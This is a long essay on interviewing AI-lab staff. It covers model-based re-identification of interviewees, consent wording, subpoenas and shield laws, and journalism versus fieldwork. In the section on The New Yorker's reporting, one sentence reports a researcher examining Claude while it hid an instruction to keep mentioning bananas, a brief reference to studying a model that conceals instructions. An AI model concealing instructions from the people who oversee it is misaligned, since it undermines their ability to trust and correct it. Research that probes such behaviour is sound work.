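The results don't show how often people can be identified from interviews in general, because everyone in the test had a public profile. Professors were the easiest to identify and actors the hardest, probably because professors' work is distinctive and easy to find online. Many researchers at frontier labs also publish papers, so they may be similarly easy to identify. But both studies used whole transcripts, while most interview studies of AI practitioners publish only selected quotations, which give a model much less information. This is a good reason not to release full transcripts, even though other scholars would like to check them.

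Models also name the wrong people. In some of the artificial interviews, the right name appeared in the search results but the model chose someone else, and in 81.6% of those cases it named a specific person. An employer who used a model to identify who gave a critical interview could punish an employee who never gave one.

### What a consent form can promise

A day after the release, Li told Anthropic about the matches and suggested withdrawing the dataset and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and had been advised not to mention identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described its redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified the description of the dataset but had taken no further action by January 8, 2026.

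If participants agreed to publication in those terms, Anthropic had permission to publish, but they may not have understood the risk. The AI interviewer told people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". It began the scientists' interviews by asking them to describe a recent research project from first idea to final result. A scientist could hardly answer that question well and also follow the advice to leave out identifying details.

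Interviewers in ordinary studies also promise more than they can deliver. Field and colleagues told participants that their answers would appear "without any personally identifying details", but a researcher can't know which details would identify a participant to coworkers. The team also spoke of anonymizing the transcripts within 48 hours. But participants could review their quotations before publication, so the team presumably still knew who had said what, which would make the interviews confidential rather than anonymous by Tolich and Tumilty's definition.

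In a consent form, a researcher can truthfully promise things she controls, such as leaving out the participant's name and employer, keeping the transcript from the company, deleting the recording by a certain date, and showing the participant every quotation before publication. She should also state the deadline for withdrawing and warn that a court might order her to hand over any research material she still has.

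Some of these choices are easier to make after the interview, when the participant knows what she has said. In *An alternative approach to deductive disclosure*, Kaiser recommends giving participants a second form at that point, with several options for how the researcher may use the material. Kaiser also advises researchers to think about who will read the study. For research on an AI company, the readers will probably include the participant's managers. An accurate form for such a study might read: "We will not name you or your employer. People who have worked with you may still recognize you, and future software may make it easier for others to identify you."

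## Legal protection of interview records, for scholars and for journalists

A consent form has to mention court orders because a researcher's promise of confidentiality doesn't bind a judge. Suppose a sociologist records an engineer saying that her manager cut a warning from a safety report. A customer harmed by the product may want the tape for a lawsuit, and a prosecutor or the engineer's employer may want it too. Their chances of getting it depend mostly on the kind of case and the court.

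A subpoena is a legal demand to testify or hand over documents. In an American lawsuit, either side's lawyers can send one to someone who isn't involved in the dispute. That person can ask a judge to cancel ("quash") it. Anyone who loses that request and still refuses to comply is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine or jail them. A testimonial privilege is a legal right to refuse, like the one that covers what clients tell their lawyers. A shield law is a statute that gives journalists, and sometimes others, such a privilege.

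An ethics board can approve a researcher's promise of confidentiality, but it can't create a legal privilege, as constitutions, legislatures and courts can. The board applies the rules for research on people, which govern the researcher's conduct but give her no right to defy a court. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court's main ruling on reporters' sources, Justice White repeats an old rule that no "pledge of privacy nor oath of secrecy" can defeat a court's demand for the truth.

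### Microsoft and the Netscape interviews

The most encouraging American precedent for scholars of technology companies dates from the 1990s, when Michael Cusumano of MIT and David Yoffie of Harvard Business School were writing a book about Netscape, whose web browser was losing users to Microsoft's. They interviewed more than 40 current and former Netscape employees. Their non-disclosure agreement with the company allowed them to reveal its proprietary information only under a court order, and only after Netscape had a chance to object. They also promised all interviewees a chance to correct or object to their own quotations before publication.

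In May 1998 the US government and several states sued Microsoft under antitrust law. They alleged, among other things, that it had required computer manufacturers to install its browser if they wanted Windows. Microsoft's main defense was that Netscape had ruined itself, and the book's manuscript quoted Netscape people on some of the company's mistakes. That September Microsoft subpoenaed the professors' notes, tapes, transcripts and correspondence. They handed over some correspondence and refused the rest. A trial judge in Massachusetts sided with them, and so did the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England.

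In *Cusumano v. Microsoft*, Selya (1998) argues that scholars should get the same protection as journalists for research they mean to publish, because both gather information for the public and the sources of both would stop talking if anyone could subpoena the notes. The protection isn't absolute. The party that wants the records must first show that its claim to need them isn't frivolous, and the researcher must then give a reason for withholding them. Finally, the judge weighs the need against the interest in confidentiality and the harm that disclosure would do to the flow of information.

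Microsoft easily passed the first step, since the tapes probably contained useful evidence. But the manuscript named the people it quoted, and Microsoft had obtained it while there was still time to question them. Selya notes that the company had enough lawyers to do so, since at least eight had worked on its appeal brief. Management scholars also depend on insiders who have no duty to talk to them, and an order to hand over the tapes would have made such people warier of every researcher. The two professors had no stake in the antitrust case, and courts give special weight to the burden on outsiders.

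The researchers' promise of confidentiality was rather loose. A Netscape official sat in on the interviews, managers saw the planned quotations before the interviewees did, and outside reviewers read the manuscript. The court still found the interviews confidential enough to deserve significant protection, partly because nobody else had seen the complete tapes and transcripts.

The victory had limits. The trial judge could still examine particular tapes in private, and order their release if a quotation in the book conflicted with other evidence. The appeals court asked only whether the trial judge had weighed the interests reasonably, so another judge might have been free to decide the other way. The appeals court did not decide whether records that aren't confidential get any protection, and its rulings don't bind the federal courts in California, where several frontier labs are headquartered.

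The court's reasoning poses a problem for researchers who disguise their participants. Microsoft lost partly because it could identify the interviewees from the book and question them itself. If a study calls an engineer "Kate" and hides her employer, a lawyer can't find her to question her and so has a better argument for needing the transcript. But the researcher could also point to a firmer promise of confidentiality, so it's hard to say which side would gain more.

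### When a prosecutor asks

Paul Branzburg, a Kentucky newspaper reporter, watched two people make hashish and promised not to name them. A grand jury, a group of citizens who decide whether the evidence justifies a criminal charge, then demanded the names. The Supreme Court ruled on his case along with those of two journalists who had covered the Black Panthers. By five votes to four, it held that the First Amendment gives reporters no right to refuse a grand jury's relevant questions. Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, allowed for an exception if officials investigate in bad faith or to harass the press.

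One of White's reasons was that judges would otherwise have to decide who counts as a journalist. He wrote that novelists, pollsters and academic researchers also inform the public and could say just as truthfully that they rely on confidential sources. Selya later used this resemblance between scholars and reporters to protect both, although White had used it as an argument against protecting either.

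Rik Scarce, a doctoral student in sociology at Washington State University, went to jail for refusing to tell a grand jury about a conversation that he said was part of his research. He had written a book about radical environmentalists, and one of the activists in it, Rodney Coronado, was looking after his house in August 1991 when someone broke into the university's animal laboratories. The intruders released or stole animals and did about $100,000 of damage. Two or three days later, Scarce, his wife and Coronado talked about the break-in over breakfast. Scarce received immunity from prosecution and answered the grand jury's general questions, but he refused to discuss the breakfast conversation.

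Hug (1993), in *In re Grand Jury Proceedings*, explains why the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, upheld the contempt finding against Scarce. The court was willing to assume that scholars have the same freedom as the press, but this didn't help Scarce because reporters have no privilege before a grand jury either, and he hadn't claimed that the questions were irrelevant or asked in bad faith. Hug could find no court that had ever let a scholar withhold relevant information from a federal grand jury acting in good faith. The closest example was a trial court ruling that protected a sociology student who had taken notes while working as a waiter in a restaurant under investigation. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 1984 and sent the case back because the student hadn't provided enough evidence.

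Scarce spent about five months in jail. *Judge frees sociologist who was jailed for refusing to reveal sources* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1993) reports that the judge released him in October because more time would probably not make him talk. Civil contempt is supposed to pressure a witness to testify, and a judge can't use it merely as punishment.

A scholar would have a better chance of protecting interview records in a civil suit in California. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains that the Ninth Circuit's protection for reporters depends on how closely a case resembles *Branzburg*. A lawsuit between private parties resembles it much less than a grand jury inquiry does. Selya also cites *Shoen v. Shoen*, a 1993 Ninth Circuit decision under which the kind of publication isn't decisive and even material that isn't confidential gets some protection.

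### The Belfast tapes

Between 2001 and 2006, Boston College's Belfast Project recorded interviews with former members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and other paramilitary groups from the conflict in Northern Ireland. Before the project began, the librarian in charge warned its director, the journalist Ed Moloney, that he couldn't guarantee the college would be able to refuse a court order. Moloney's contract therefore required the project to promise confidentiality only "to the extent American law allows". The forms that interviewees signed left out those words and said that the interviewee would control any release of the interview until death.

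In 2011 the British authorities requested the interviews under a treaty on criminal cases, as part of an investigation into the abduction and killing of Jean McConville. She was a Belfast woman who disappeared in 1972 after people came to think she was an informer. Moloney and one of his interviewers, Anthony McIntyre, tried to stop the release and lost. According to Lynch (2012), the court held in *In re Request from the United Kingdom* that having to break a promise of confidentiality in answer to a criminal subpoena doesn't in itself violate the researcher's rights. Lynch calls the trouble over the forms avoidable, but adds that accurate forms wouldn't have given the researchers a constitutional right. Judge Torruella agreed with the result reluctantly. He thought the First Amendment protected such research, but that the Supreme Court had already found this protection too weak to stop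 a criminal investigation.

The college had more success with its own appeal. A trial judge had read more than 170 interviews and ordered the release of 85. Torruella (2013), writing for the court this time, rejected both the government's claim that courts had to enforce these subpoenas without reviewing them and the college's request for a stricter test than ordinary relevance. The appeals judges read the material themselves and found that only 11 of the 85 interviews had anything to do with McConville. One participant, "Z", had given 42 interviews about events over several decades, and only two were relevant.

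The paramilitaries had a much firmer promise of confidentiality than the Netscape employees but got much less protection, because the police were investigating a killing and Microsoft only wanted evidence for a civil suit. An inquiry into an AI company could resemble either case, though a regulator's might be closer to the police's. Lynch relies partly on a 1990 case in which the Supreme Court made the University of Pennsylvania give confidential peer reviews to a federal agency investigating discrimination.

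The case also shows how much a researcher depends on her university. Boston College received the subpoenas and chose not to appeal the order to release the interviews with Dolours Price, a former IRA member. Moloney and McIntyre couldn't appeal on its behalf, and Torruella doubted that a college could ever adequately represent researchers who had risked their reputations and safety. A doctoral student planning to interview people at AI labs would do well to ask beforehand whether the university will fight a subpoena and who will pay.

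Rulings against scholars can also hurt reporters. Two months after Lynch's opinion, prosecutors cited it in a letter, the Department of Justice's *Supplemental Authority in United States v. Sterling* (2012), in a leak case where they wanted the journalist James Risen to testify.

### What journalists have that scholars usually lack

White pointed out that legislatures were free to protect reporters. Seventeen states had shield laws at the time. According to a recent press release from the Massachusetts Senate, 41 states now have them, and the Senate has passed a bill to add Massachusetts.

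Whether a sociologist can use such a law depends on its wording. The Kentucky statute in Branzburg's case covered people who worked for, or had a connection with, the newspaper or broadcaster that published the information, so it would leave out most academics. Unusually, Delaware's definition of a reporter expressly includes scholars who do enough work of this kind. California protects people connected with newspapers, magazines and other periodicals. A sociologist there would have to persuade a judge that an academic journal counts as a periodical and that writing for it is enough of a connection.

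The Kentucky courts also decided that the state's statute let Branzburg withhold an informant's name but not his own observations. This distinction would be bad for ethnographers. A sociologist who saw the manager cut the warning would have to describe it, while one who interviewed the engineer afterwards could at least withhold the engineer's name.

State shield laws don't bind federal investigators, and there is no federal shield law. TRT World's *Why is Trump trying to scuttle proposed law to protect journalists?* reports that the House of Representatives unanimously passed a federal shield bill, the PRESS Act, in 2024, and that Donald Trump later told Republicans to kill it. On its campaign page, *Pass the PRESS Act*, the Freedom of the Press Foundation still asks people to support the bill. The bill was meant to protect people who investigate, write, edit or publish news, so a sociologist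 might not have qualified.

An internal Justice Department policy gives journalists some protection. Under the version in force in August 2026 (eCFR, *Policy regarding obtaining information from, or records of, members of the news media*), prosecutors usually need the attorney general's approval to subpoena a journalist. In a criminal case, they should have grounds from other sources to believe that someone committed a crime and that the information is essential. They should also have tried to get the information elsewhere and to negotiate with the journalist. If they seek records from a phone or internet company, they can delay telling the journalist for up to 90 days.

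In 2022 the Department of Justice gave up most subpoenas and searches aimed at ordinary newsgathering. Its *Policy Regarding Obtaining Information from, or Records of, Members* (2025) reversed this and presented the change as a return to decades of earlier practice. The department's *Updated Policy Regarding Obtaining Information From, or Records of, Members* (2025), the attorney general's memo announcing the change, opens with complaints about federal employees who leak to the media. In February 2026 a lawyer for the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press testified about an FBI raid on a *Washington Post* reporter's home in a leak investigation. The committee's *In House testimony, RCFP highlights Trump administration’s threats to press freedom* (2026) calls the raid unprecedented.

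The policy doesn't mention scholars or define "members of the news media", so a prosecutor could reasonably conclude that it doesn't apply to a sociologist. Even journalists can't enforce it in court, though a prosecutor who ignores it may face discipline. It also doesn't restrict private companies, which can subpoena both journalists and scholars.

### Certificates of Confidentiality

Scholars have one protection that reporters don't, the Certificate of Confidentiality, which Congress provided for in the Public Health Service Act. Unless a participant consents, it forbids the researcher to disclose identifiable, sensitive information about them in any federal, state or local legal proceeding, civil or criminal. It also covers records without names if their details, taken together, could identify someone. Exceptions include laws that require doctors to report infectious diseases.

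The National Institutes of Health (NIH) automatically issues Certificates of Confidentiality for research it funds that collects identifiable, sensitive information. Researchers with other funding can apply for one. The statute's wording, "biomedical, behavioral, clinical, or other research", sounds broad enough to include interviews at an AI company, but NIH grants these requests for subjects connected with health. A study of burnout among people who test models for violent content would have a fair chance of approval, but a study of who overruled a safety team before a launch probably wouldn't, unless the researcher could show a real connection with health. Adding a few questions about stress just to qualify would be a mistake, because a court might later question whether the certificate covers the rest of the interview.

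If a certificate of confidentiality had covered the Belfast interviews, Boston College could have relied on a federal statute as well as the Constitution. But courts have rarely tested these certificates, and it seems unlikely that a health agency would have issued one for a history of the IRA.

### Britain and Europe

In Britain, the Contempt of Court Act 1981 bars courts from making a person reveal the source of information in a publication for which that person is responsible, unless disclosure is necessary for justice, national security, or the prevention of disorder or crime. The wording isn't limited to journalists, so an academic author could try to rely on it. The Act protects the source's identity, but is less help against a demand for an entire transcript.

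The European Union's Media Freedom Act limits how governments can make journalists reveal their sources, but it was written for media organizations and their staff. EU data protection law controls how researchers store and share interviews, but allows disclosure under a lawful court order.

Christopher Gillberg, a professor at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, promised confidentiality to families in a study of children with attention problems. Two other researchers obtained court orders for access to the records, which belonged to the public university. Gillberg refused to release them, and a criminal court convicted him of misuse of office. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint. Sweden's rules on public access to official documents are unusually broad, so a similar case would be less likely at a private university or in another country.

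### The engineer's risk and the sociologist's

A privilege for scholars would stop a court from forcing a sociologist to hand over the tape of an interview with an engineer. It wouldn't stop the engineer's employer from learning about the interview in another way, such as from messages on a company laptop, or stop a lawyer from questioning the engineer under oath. The court in *Cusumano* protected the researchers' tapes partly because Microsoft could have questioned the interviewees instead.

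A non-disclosure agreement usually binds only the engineer, but a researcher who signs one to get access, as Cusumano and Yoffie did, takes on a similar risk.

Under trade secret law, a company can sue an employee who reveals a trade secret in an interview, and it can sue an interviewer who acquires the secret knowing that the employee had a duty to keep it. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An unreleased training method would be an obvious example. The story of the missing warning is much less likely to qualify, although a company might argue that the test results behind it do. The interviewer can reduce the risk to both of them by saying at the start that she doesn't want technical details and by stopping a participant who begins to give them.

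The sociologist might also be sued for giving the engineer's name to a company that merely asked for it. Lynch cites *Cohen v. Cowles Media*, a 1991 ruling that the First Amendment doesn't prevent a source from winning damages when a newspaper breaks its promise of confidentiality.

Whistleblower laws probably won't help the engineer here. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, bars frontier model developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the act. It protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem. A university researcher isn't on that list. The act also covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so the engineer might not qualify no matter whom she told. The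 federal trade secrets statute similarly protects someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime, but not someone who tells a sociologist.

An employee who wants to expose a danger is therefore safer reporting it to the attorney general first. If she also talks to a researcher, that report doesn't automatically protect the interview.

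### Subpoenas in AI lawsuits

The AI industry is now the subject of major lawsuits, and companies have already sought records from outsiders. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small AI policy advocacy group, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his home. OpenAI had sent it as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, and Calvin said it asked for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Other nonprofits that had criticized the company said they had received subpoenas too. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in a court filing and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were working with Musk.

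Encode's situation differs from that of Cusumano and Yoffie because it isn't a university and had taken a position in the case. But a sociologist who interviews former OpenAI employees has records much like the ones Calvin described. If she has also campaigned against the company or advised its opponents, a judge may be less inclined to treat her as uninvolved in the dispute.

It isn't clear whether anyone has demanded a scholar's interviews with AI practitioners. Lawyers don't normally file this kind of subpoena with the court unless someone contests it. *Cusumano*, *Scarce* and the Belfast cases are known because someone refused to comply. If a university complied without objecting, or persuaded the other side to withdraw, the public might never find out.

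Most existing studies seem to face a low risk of subpoena, because opinions about automated research or the difficulty of fairness reviews would be of little use to a litigant. The field lacks studies in which employees describe who saw a worrying test result and why the launch went ahead. Those studies would face a much greater risk, because someone suing over the launch would want the recordings.

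A researcher can lower this risk by deleting recordings and the list of real names according to the schedule she gave participants. She has to do so before any dispute arises, since destroying records after a subpoena arrives, or once a lawsuit is foreseeable, can be an offense. Even after deletion, she can be questioned about what she remembers, as Scarce was when a grand jury asked him what people had said at breakfast.

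## How academic fieldwork differs from journalism

Unlike most scholars of AI companies, journalists have published employees' accounts of what happened before particular launches. In July 2024, for example, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its model GPT-4o into a single week. Reporters and scholars interview many of the same kinds of people, but reporters usually try to establish that something happened at a named company, while most scholars in this field describe patterns across companies they don't name.

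### One shortened test, two investigations

Suppose a tester at an AI lab says her team had three weeks to check a new model for deception, and that a vice president cut the time to five days to keep the launch date.

A reporter who hears this will look for other people who were there. Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI, describes how she keeps track of such people in *‘Every Reporter has an AI Story to Tell’*, an interview for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). For each investigation, she makes a spreadsheet that lists every source, whether they have replied, her interview notes and sometimes the terms on which they agreed to talk. A sociologist would more likely have recruited the tester as one of 25 people from several labs. He might never approach her teammates, because he wants a varied sample and because his questions could reveal that she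 had talked.

A reporter negotiates terms with each source. "On the record" means she can quote the source by name. "On background" usually means she can use the information but not the name, and "off the record" means she can't publish it at all, though people use these terms loosely. A sociologist offers every participant the same consent form, which usually gives them some time to withdraw, whereas a reporter's source normally can't take back an on-the-record remark. In many states, a shield law may help a reporter protect a confidential source.

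The reporter needs to confirm the story with a second witness or a document, such as a calendar that shows both test dates. The sociologist labels the passage "testing time cut" and checks whether people at other labs describe similar cuts. If six of them do, he has good evidence that this happens in the industry, but their stories don't confirm that this vice president shortened this test.

Before publication, many reporters send the company a "no surprises" email that sets out what the story will say and invites a reply. Hao told GIJN that she didn't know how to do this properly early in her career, and that a thorough email strengthens the reporting. The sociologist rarely asks the company for a reply, because he doesn't name it and asking might expose the tester.

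OpenAI's reply added a good deal to the *Post*'s story. According to Futurism, a spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but admitted the launch had been stressful for staff. An unnamed member of the preparedness team, which assesses severe risks, said practice runs had left enough time, although the testing was "squeezed". The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* quotes a passage in which the same person said the team was rethinking its approach. Readers could see that the dispute was mostly about whether a week was enough. A sociologist who had interviewed only the unhappy testers might never have heard about the practice runs.

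### Fact-checkers and peer reviewers

At magazines that employ fact-checkers, someone other than the writer goes through the draft line by line and asks for the recording, document or person behind each statement. Newspapers mostly leave this to reporters and editors, and book publishers usually leave it to authors. An academic peer reviewer reads a finished paper and judges whether the method supports the conclusions. Reviewers rarely see transcripts, so they usually couldn't tell whether an interviewee had said five days or eight. A fact-checker would probably catch a misreported number, but might not ask whether the interviewee's experience was typical.

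Errors get through both systems. *Empire of AI* claimed that a data center Google had proposed near Santiago, Chile, could need over a thousand times as much water as the local population (WIRED, 2025). Hao (2025) traced the mistake to a government document that labeled the residents' water use in liters when the figures were in cubic meters, which are a thousand times larger. With the right units, the data center could use up to 5.33 billion liters a year, about 1.05 times the 5.10 billion that residents used.

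Hao accepts that she would have avoided the error if she had sense-checked the document. Its total, divided among the town's 88,000 residents, comes to about 58 liters each per year, less than a glass of water a day.

A reader found the problem months after publication. Masley's *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* puts the true ratio at about 0.22. Hao kept the higher figure because it is the maximum Google would be allowed to draw, and she sees no scientific consensus on how much to reduce it. Readers can check the figures because the book named the town and the numbers came from public documents. People outside Ali and colleagues' team can't check in the same way whether the intern they call James had three bosses in three months, but they can't inspect Hao's interview notes either.

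### Getting in, and being shut out

Hao's book draws on "over 300 interviews with around 260 people", along with correspondence and documents, according to its own description, quoted in C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao's new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*. About 90 of them were current or former OpenAI staff and 40 came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI, according to *Decolonizing the Future*, a podcast interview with Hao by Hendrix (2025). That leaves about 130 from elsewhere, and the people Hao interviewed include data workers in Kenya and activists in Chile. Hendrix calls the 90 "executives", but Fortune (2025) calls them employees, which is more plausible for such a large number. Hao reached about eight times as many people from OpenAI alone as Field and colleagues reached from all the frontier labs.

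Hao reported on OpenAI mostly without its help. In 2019 she spent three days inside the company for *MIT Technology Review*, and found that it tightly controlled what she could see and whom she could talk to. OpenAI refused her further interviews after her critical profile appeared, as she recalls in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’* (Cadwalladr, 2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, gave her no interview for the book (NPR, 2025). Hao thinks that losing official access taught her to find other ways to get information, and that publications that depend on scoops remain vulnerable to the companies that provide them. Her approach may draw more on unhappy employees, but she told Hendrix that some of the people she talked to love Altman and others hate him.

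Anthropic cooperated with Gideon Lewis-Kraus on "What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either", his February 2026 article in *The New Yorker*, and he visited the company over several months. In Fresh Air's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created* (2026), he says that he was quickly taken to one of the two floors open to outside visitors and had "gracious and gentle and firm PR minders". Anthropic's permission let him watch a researcher, Josh Batson, use an internal tool to examine what Claude was doing while it hid an instruction to keep mentioning bananas. It also let employees speak under their own names.

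The limits matter more when Lewis-Kraus generalizes. He told Fresh Air that "almost everyone at Anthropic" felt the company and the industry were moving too quickly. Some employees told him openly that they should slow down or even stop, so the minders evidently didn't suppress that opinion. But he can't know what almost everyone thinks from the employees he met, especially if the company helped choose them, so "many of the people I met" would be a safer claim.

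### When a journalist says "ethnography"

Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, told 80,000 Hours that she had been doing "almost these long-form AI ethnographies". She talked off the record for about an hour each with frontier-lab researchers, some friends and some strangers. She kept asking what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. Asking everyone the same question made their answers comparable.

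Anthropologists disagree about how much fieldwork an ethnography requires, but four practical tests help to compare what these journalists did.

| Test | Hao | Sun | Lewis-Kraus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Three days inside OpenAI, then years of interviews | An hour per researcher, plus much time in the same social circles | Several months of visits, with limited access |
| Systematic notes | A spreadsheet with notes on each source | A question repeated across interviews | Not described on Fresh Air |
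| Account of method | Numbers of interviews and people | Length, terms and a repeated question | Limits on where he could go |
| Consent | Terms agreed source by source | Off-the-record conversations | Some employees spoke under their own names |

By these tests, the hour-long conversations that Sun calls ethnographies are interviews. Her time at the AI community's parties and conferences is much closer to fieldwork, and few scholars who interview practitioners by video call know their social world as well as she does. The consent test is harder for her to meet. At a conference workshop, someone she describes as influential told her he was worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge after advanced AI arrived. She withholds his name, but an ethics board would also want to know whether he understood that his remark could be used in a study.

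Lewis-Kraus spent longer around a frontier lab than most scholars can, though the company's restrictions kept him from much of its daily work. His article and Hao's book can be good evidence without being ethnographies. Calling journalism ethnographic is misleading when it implies that the writer also recorded days when nothing worth publishing happened.

### What each side gets wrong

Scholars can fairly object that reporters prefer striking episodes. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues that they would build a bunker before releasing human-level AI, according to an excerpt from Hao's book that Fortune repeated. Hao attributes the remark to people who were present. They may well have remembered it correctly, but their account doesn't show how seriously he meant it or whether anyone agreed. A fieldworker at the same meeting would also have recorded the routine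 discussion of scheduling and budgets around it.

Sun reasonably replies that one person's unusual beliefs can affect large decisions because, as she told 80,000 Hours, so few people shape frontier AI. This argument is stronger for a chief scientist than for a junior engineer. She also tries to allow for exaggeration. For example, she treats talk of a "permanent underclass", people whom AI leaves without work or bargaining power, as partly an edgy joke. But she takes it somewhat seriously because young workers have told her they sought jobs at AI labs for fear of ending up in it.

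Scholars may also suspect that reporters find what they set out to find, but academics can start with an idea too. Hao told Hendrix that she wanted to show the AI industry becoming a new kind of empire before she decided to organize the book around OpenAI. Burawoy began his fieldwork in Zambia with a theory, and Ali and colleagues told participants that they were interested in barriers. In each case, it matters how hard the researcher looked for evidence against the idea.

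Journalism's use of unnamed sources is a weaker objection, at least when it comes from academic fieldworkers, who often use pseudonyms themselves. Readers can't judge the motives of either "a person familiar with the matter" or an interviewee called "Kate". A good newspaper at least requires the reporter to know who the source is and how the source knows what they claim.

Academic fieldwork usually takes longer to publish than journalism. The *Post* reported on GPT-4o's tests about two months after the model's launch in May 2024, while Nahar and colleagues finished observing their organization in November 2023 and published in 2025. A two-year-old finding about launch pressure isn't necessarily out of date, since practitioners complained about it in 2019 and were still complaining in 2025. Older findings are more likely to still apply at large companies with settled routines than at a frontier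 lab, which may have replaced its safety policy and half the relevant team by the time the paper comes out.

Scholars also avoid naming companies. If a report names OpenAI, a lawmaker can question its executives about the findings, which isn't possible when the company is called "Company B". Scholars usually do this to protect participants and have no good alternative. Journalists who complain that scholars don't release their data have a weaker case, because reporters don't usually publish their notes either, and both have the same good reason to keep transcripts private.

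### When two accounts are really one

Journalism and academic fieldwork can support each other. After Kelsey Piper's report on OpenAI's exit agreements, the company released most former employees from their promise not to criticize it, which presumably made some of them freer to talk to scholars. A sociologist who read the reporting on GPT-4o could ask testers at several labs how many days they had planned for their last test and how many they got. A reporter who had read Ali and colleagues would know to ask who set the launch date and whether the testers could delay it.

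Agreement between a newspaper article and a study is much weaker evidence if both relied on the same person. This can easily happen because reporters and researchers both often interview former employees. For example, a tester might leave a lab in April, talk to a reporter in May and give a sociologist an interview in July. She appears as "a former employee" in the article and "P14" in the study, so readers think they are two different people.

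Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the lab shortened the test, and that such an account is four times as likely to appear if it did. One account raises the probability to 80%. A second, independent account raises it to about 94%, since the odds are then 16 to 1. If the second account comes from the same tester and adds nothing new, the probability should stay at 80%.

News coverage can also make a single report look like several. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people, that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test recent models. Three other articles repeated the story without adding any witnesses: Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The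 *Post*'s earlier story may independently support this report, but readers can't tell whether any of the eight people had also talked to the *Post*.

Books can also share sources. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, on the website DeepLearning.AI, summarizes *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey's account of Altman's brief removal in 2023, which draws on insiders. Hao's book also covers the episode. Only a small group saw the main events firsthand, so Hagey and Hao may have relied on some of the same people. When Fortune (2025) covered the "OpenAI Files", a report about the company's leadership, it cited an article by Hao for what a former executive had said, so the two articles provide only one source on that point.

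Even very different authors may report similar things. Lewis-Kraus met engineers at Anthropic who were sad that they no longer wrote their own code, and the company's study of its staff had reported similar feelings two months earlier. This agreement makes it more likely that the feeling is real, but some engineers may have talked to both Lewis-Kraus and the company's researchers, and Anthropic approved both projects.

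Scholars and reporters could reduce the confusion by asking each participant who else has heard the story and publishing how many had already told it elsewhere. They could also look for witnesses with different interests. In the GPT-4o case, the preparedness team member who defended the tests is an especially useful witness because they called the tests "squeezed" despite having reason to deny that they were rushed.
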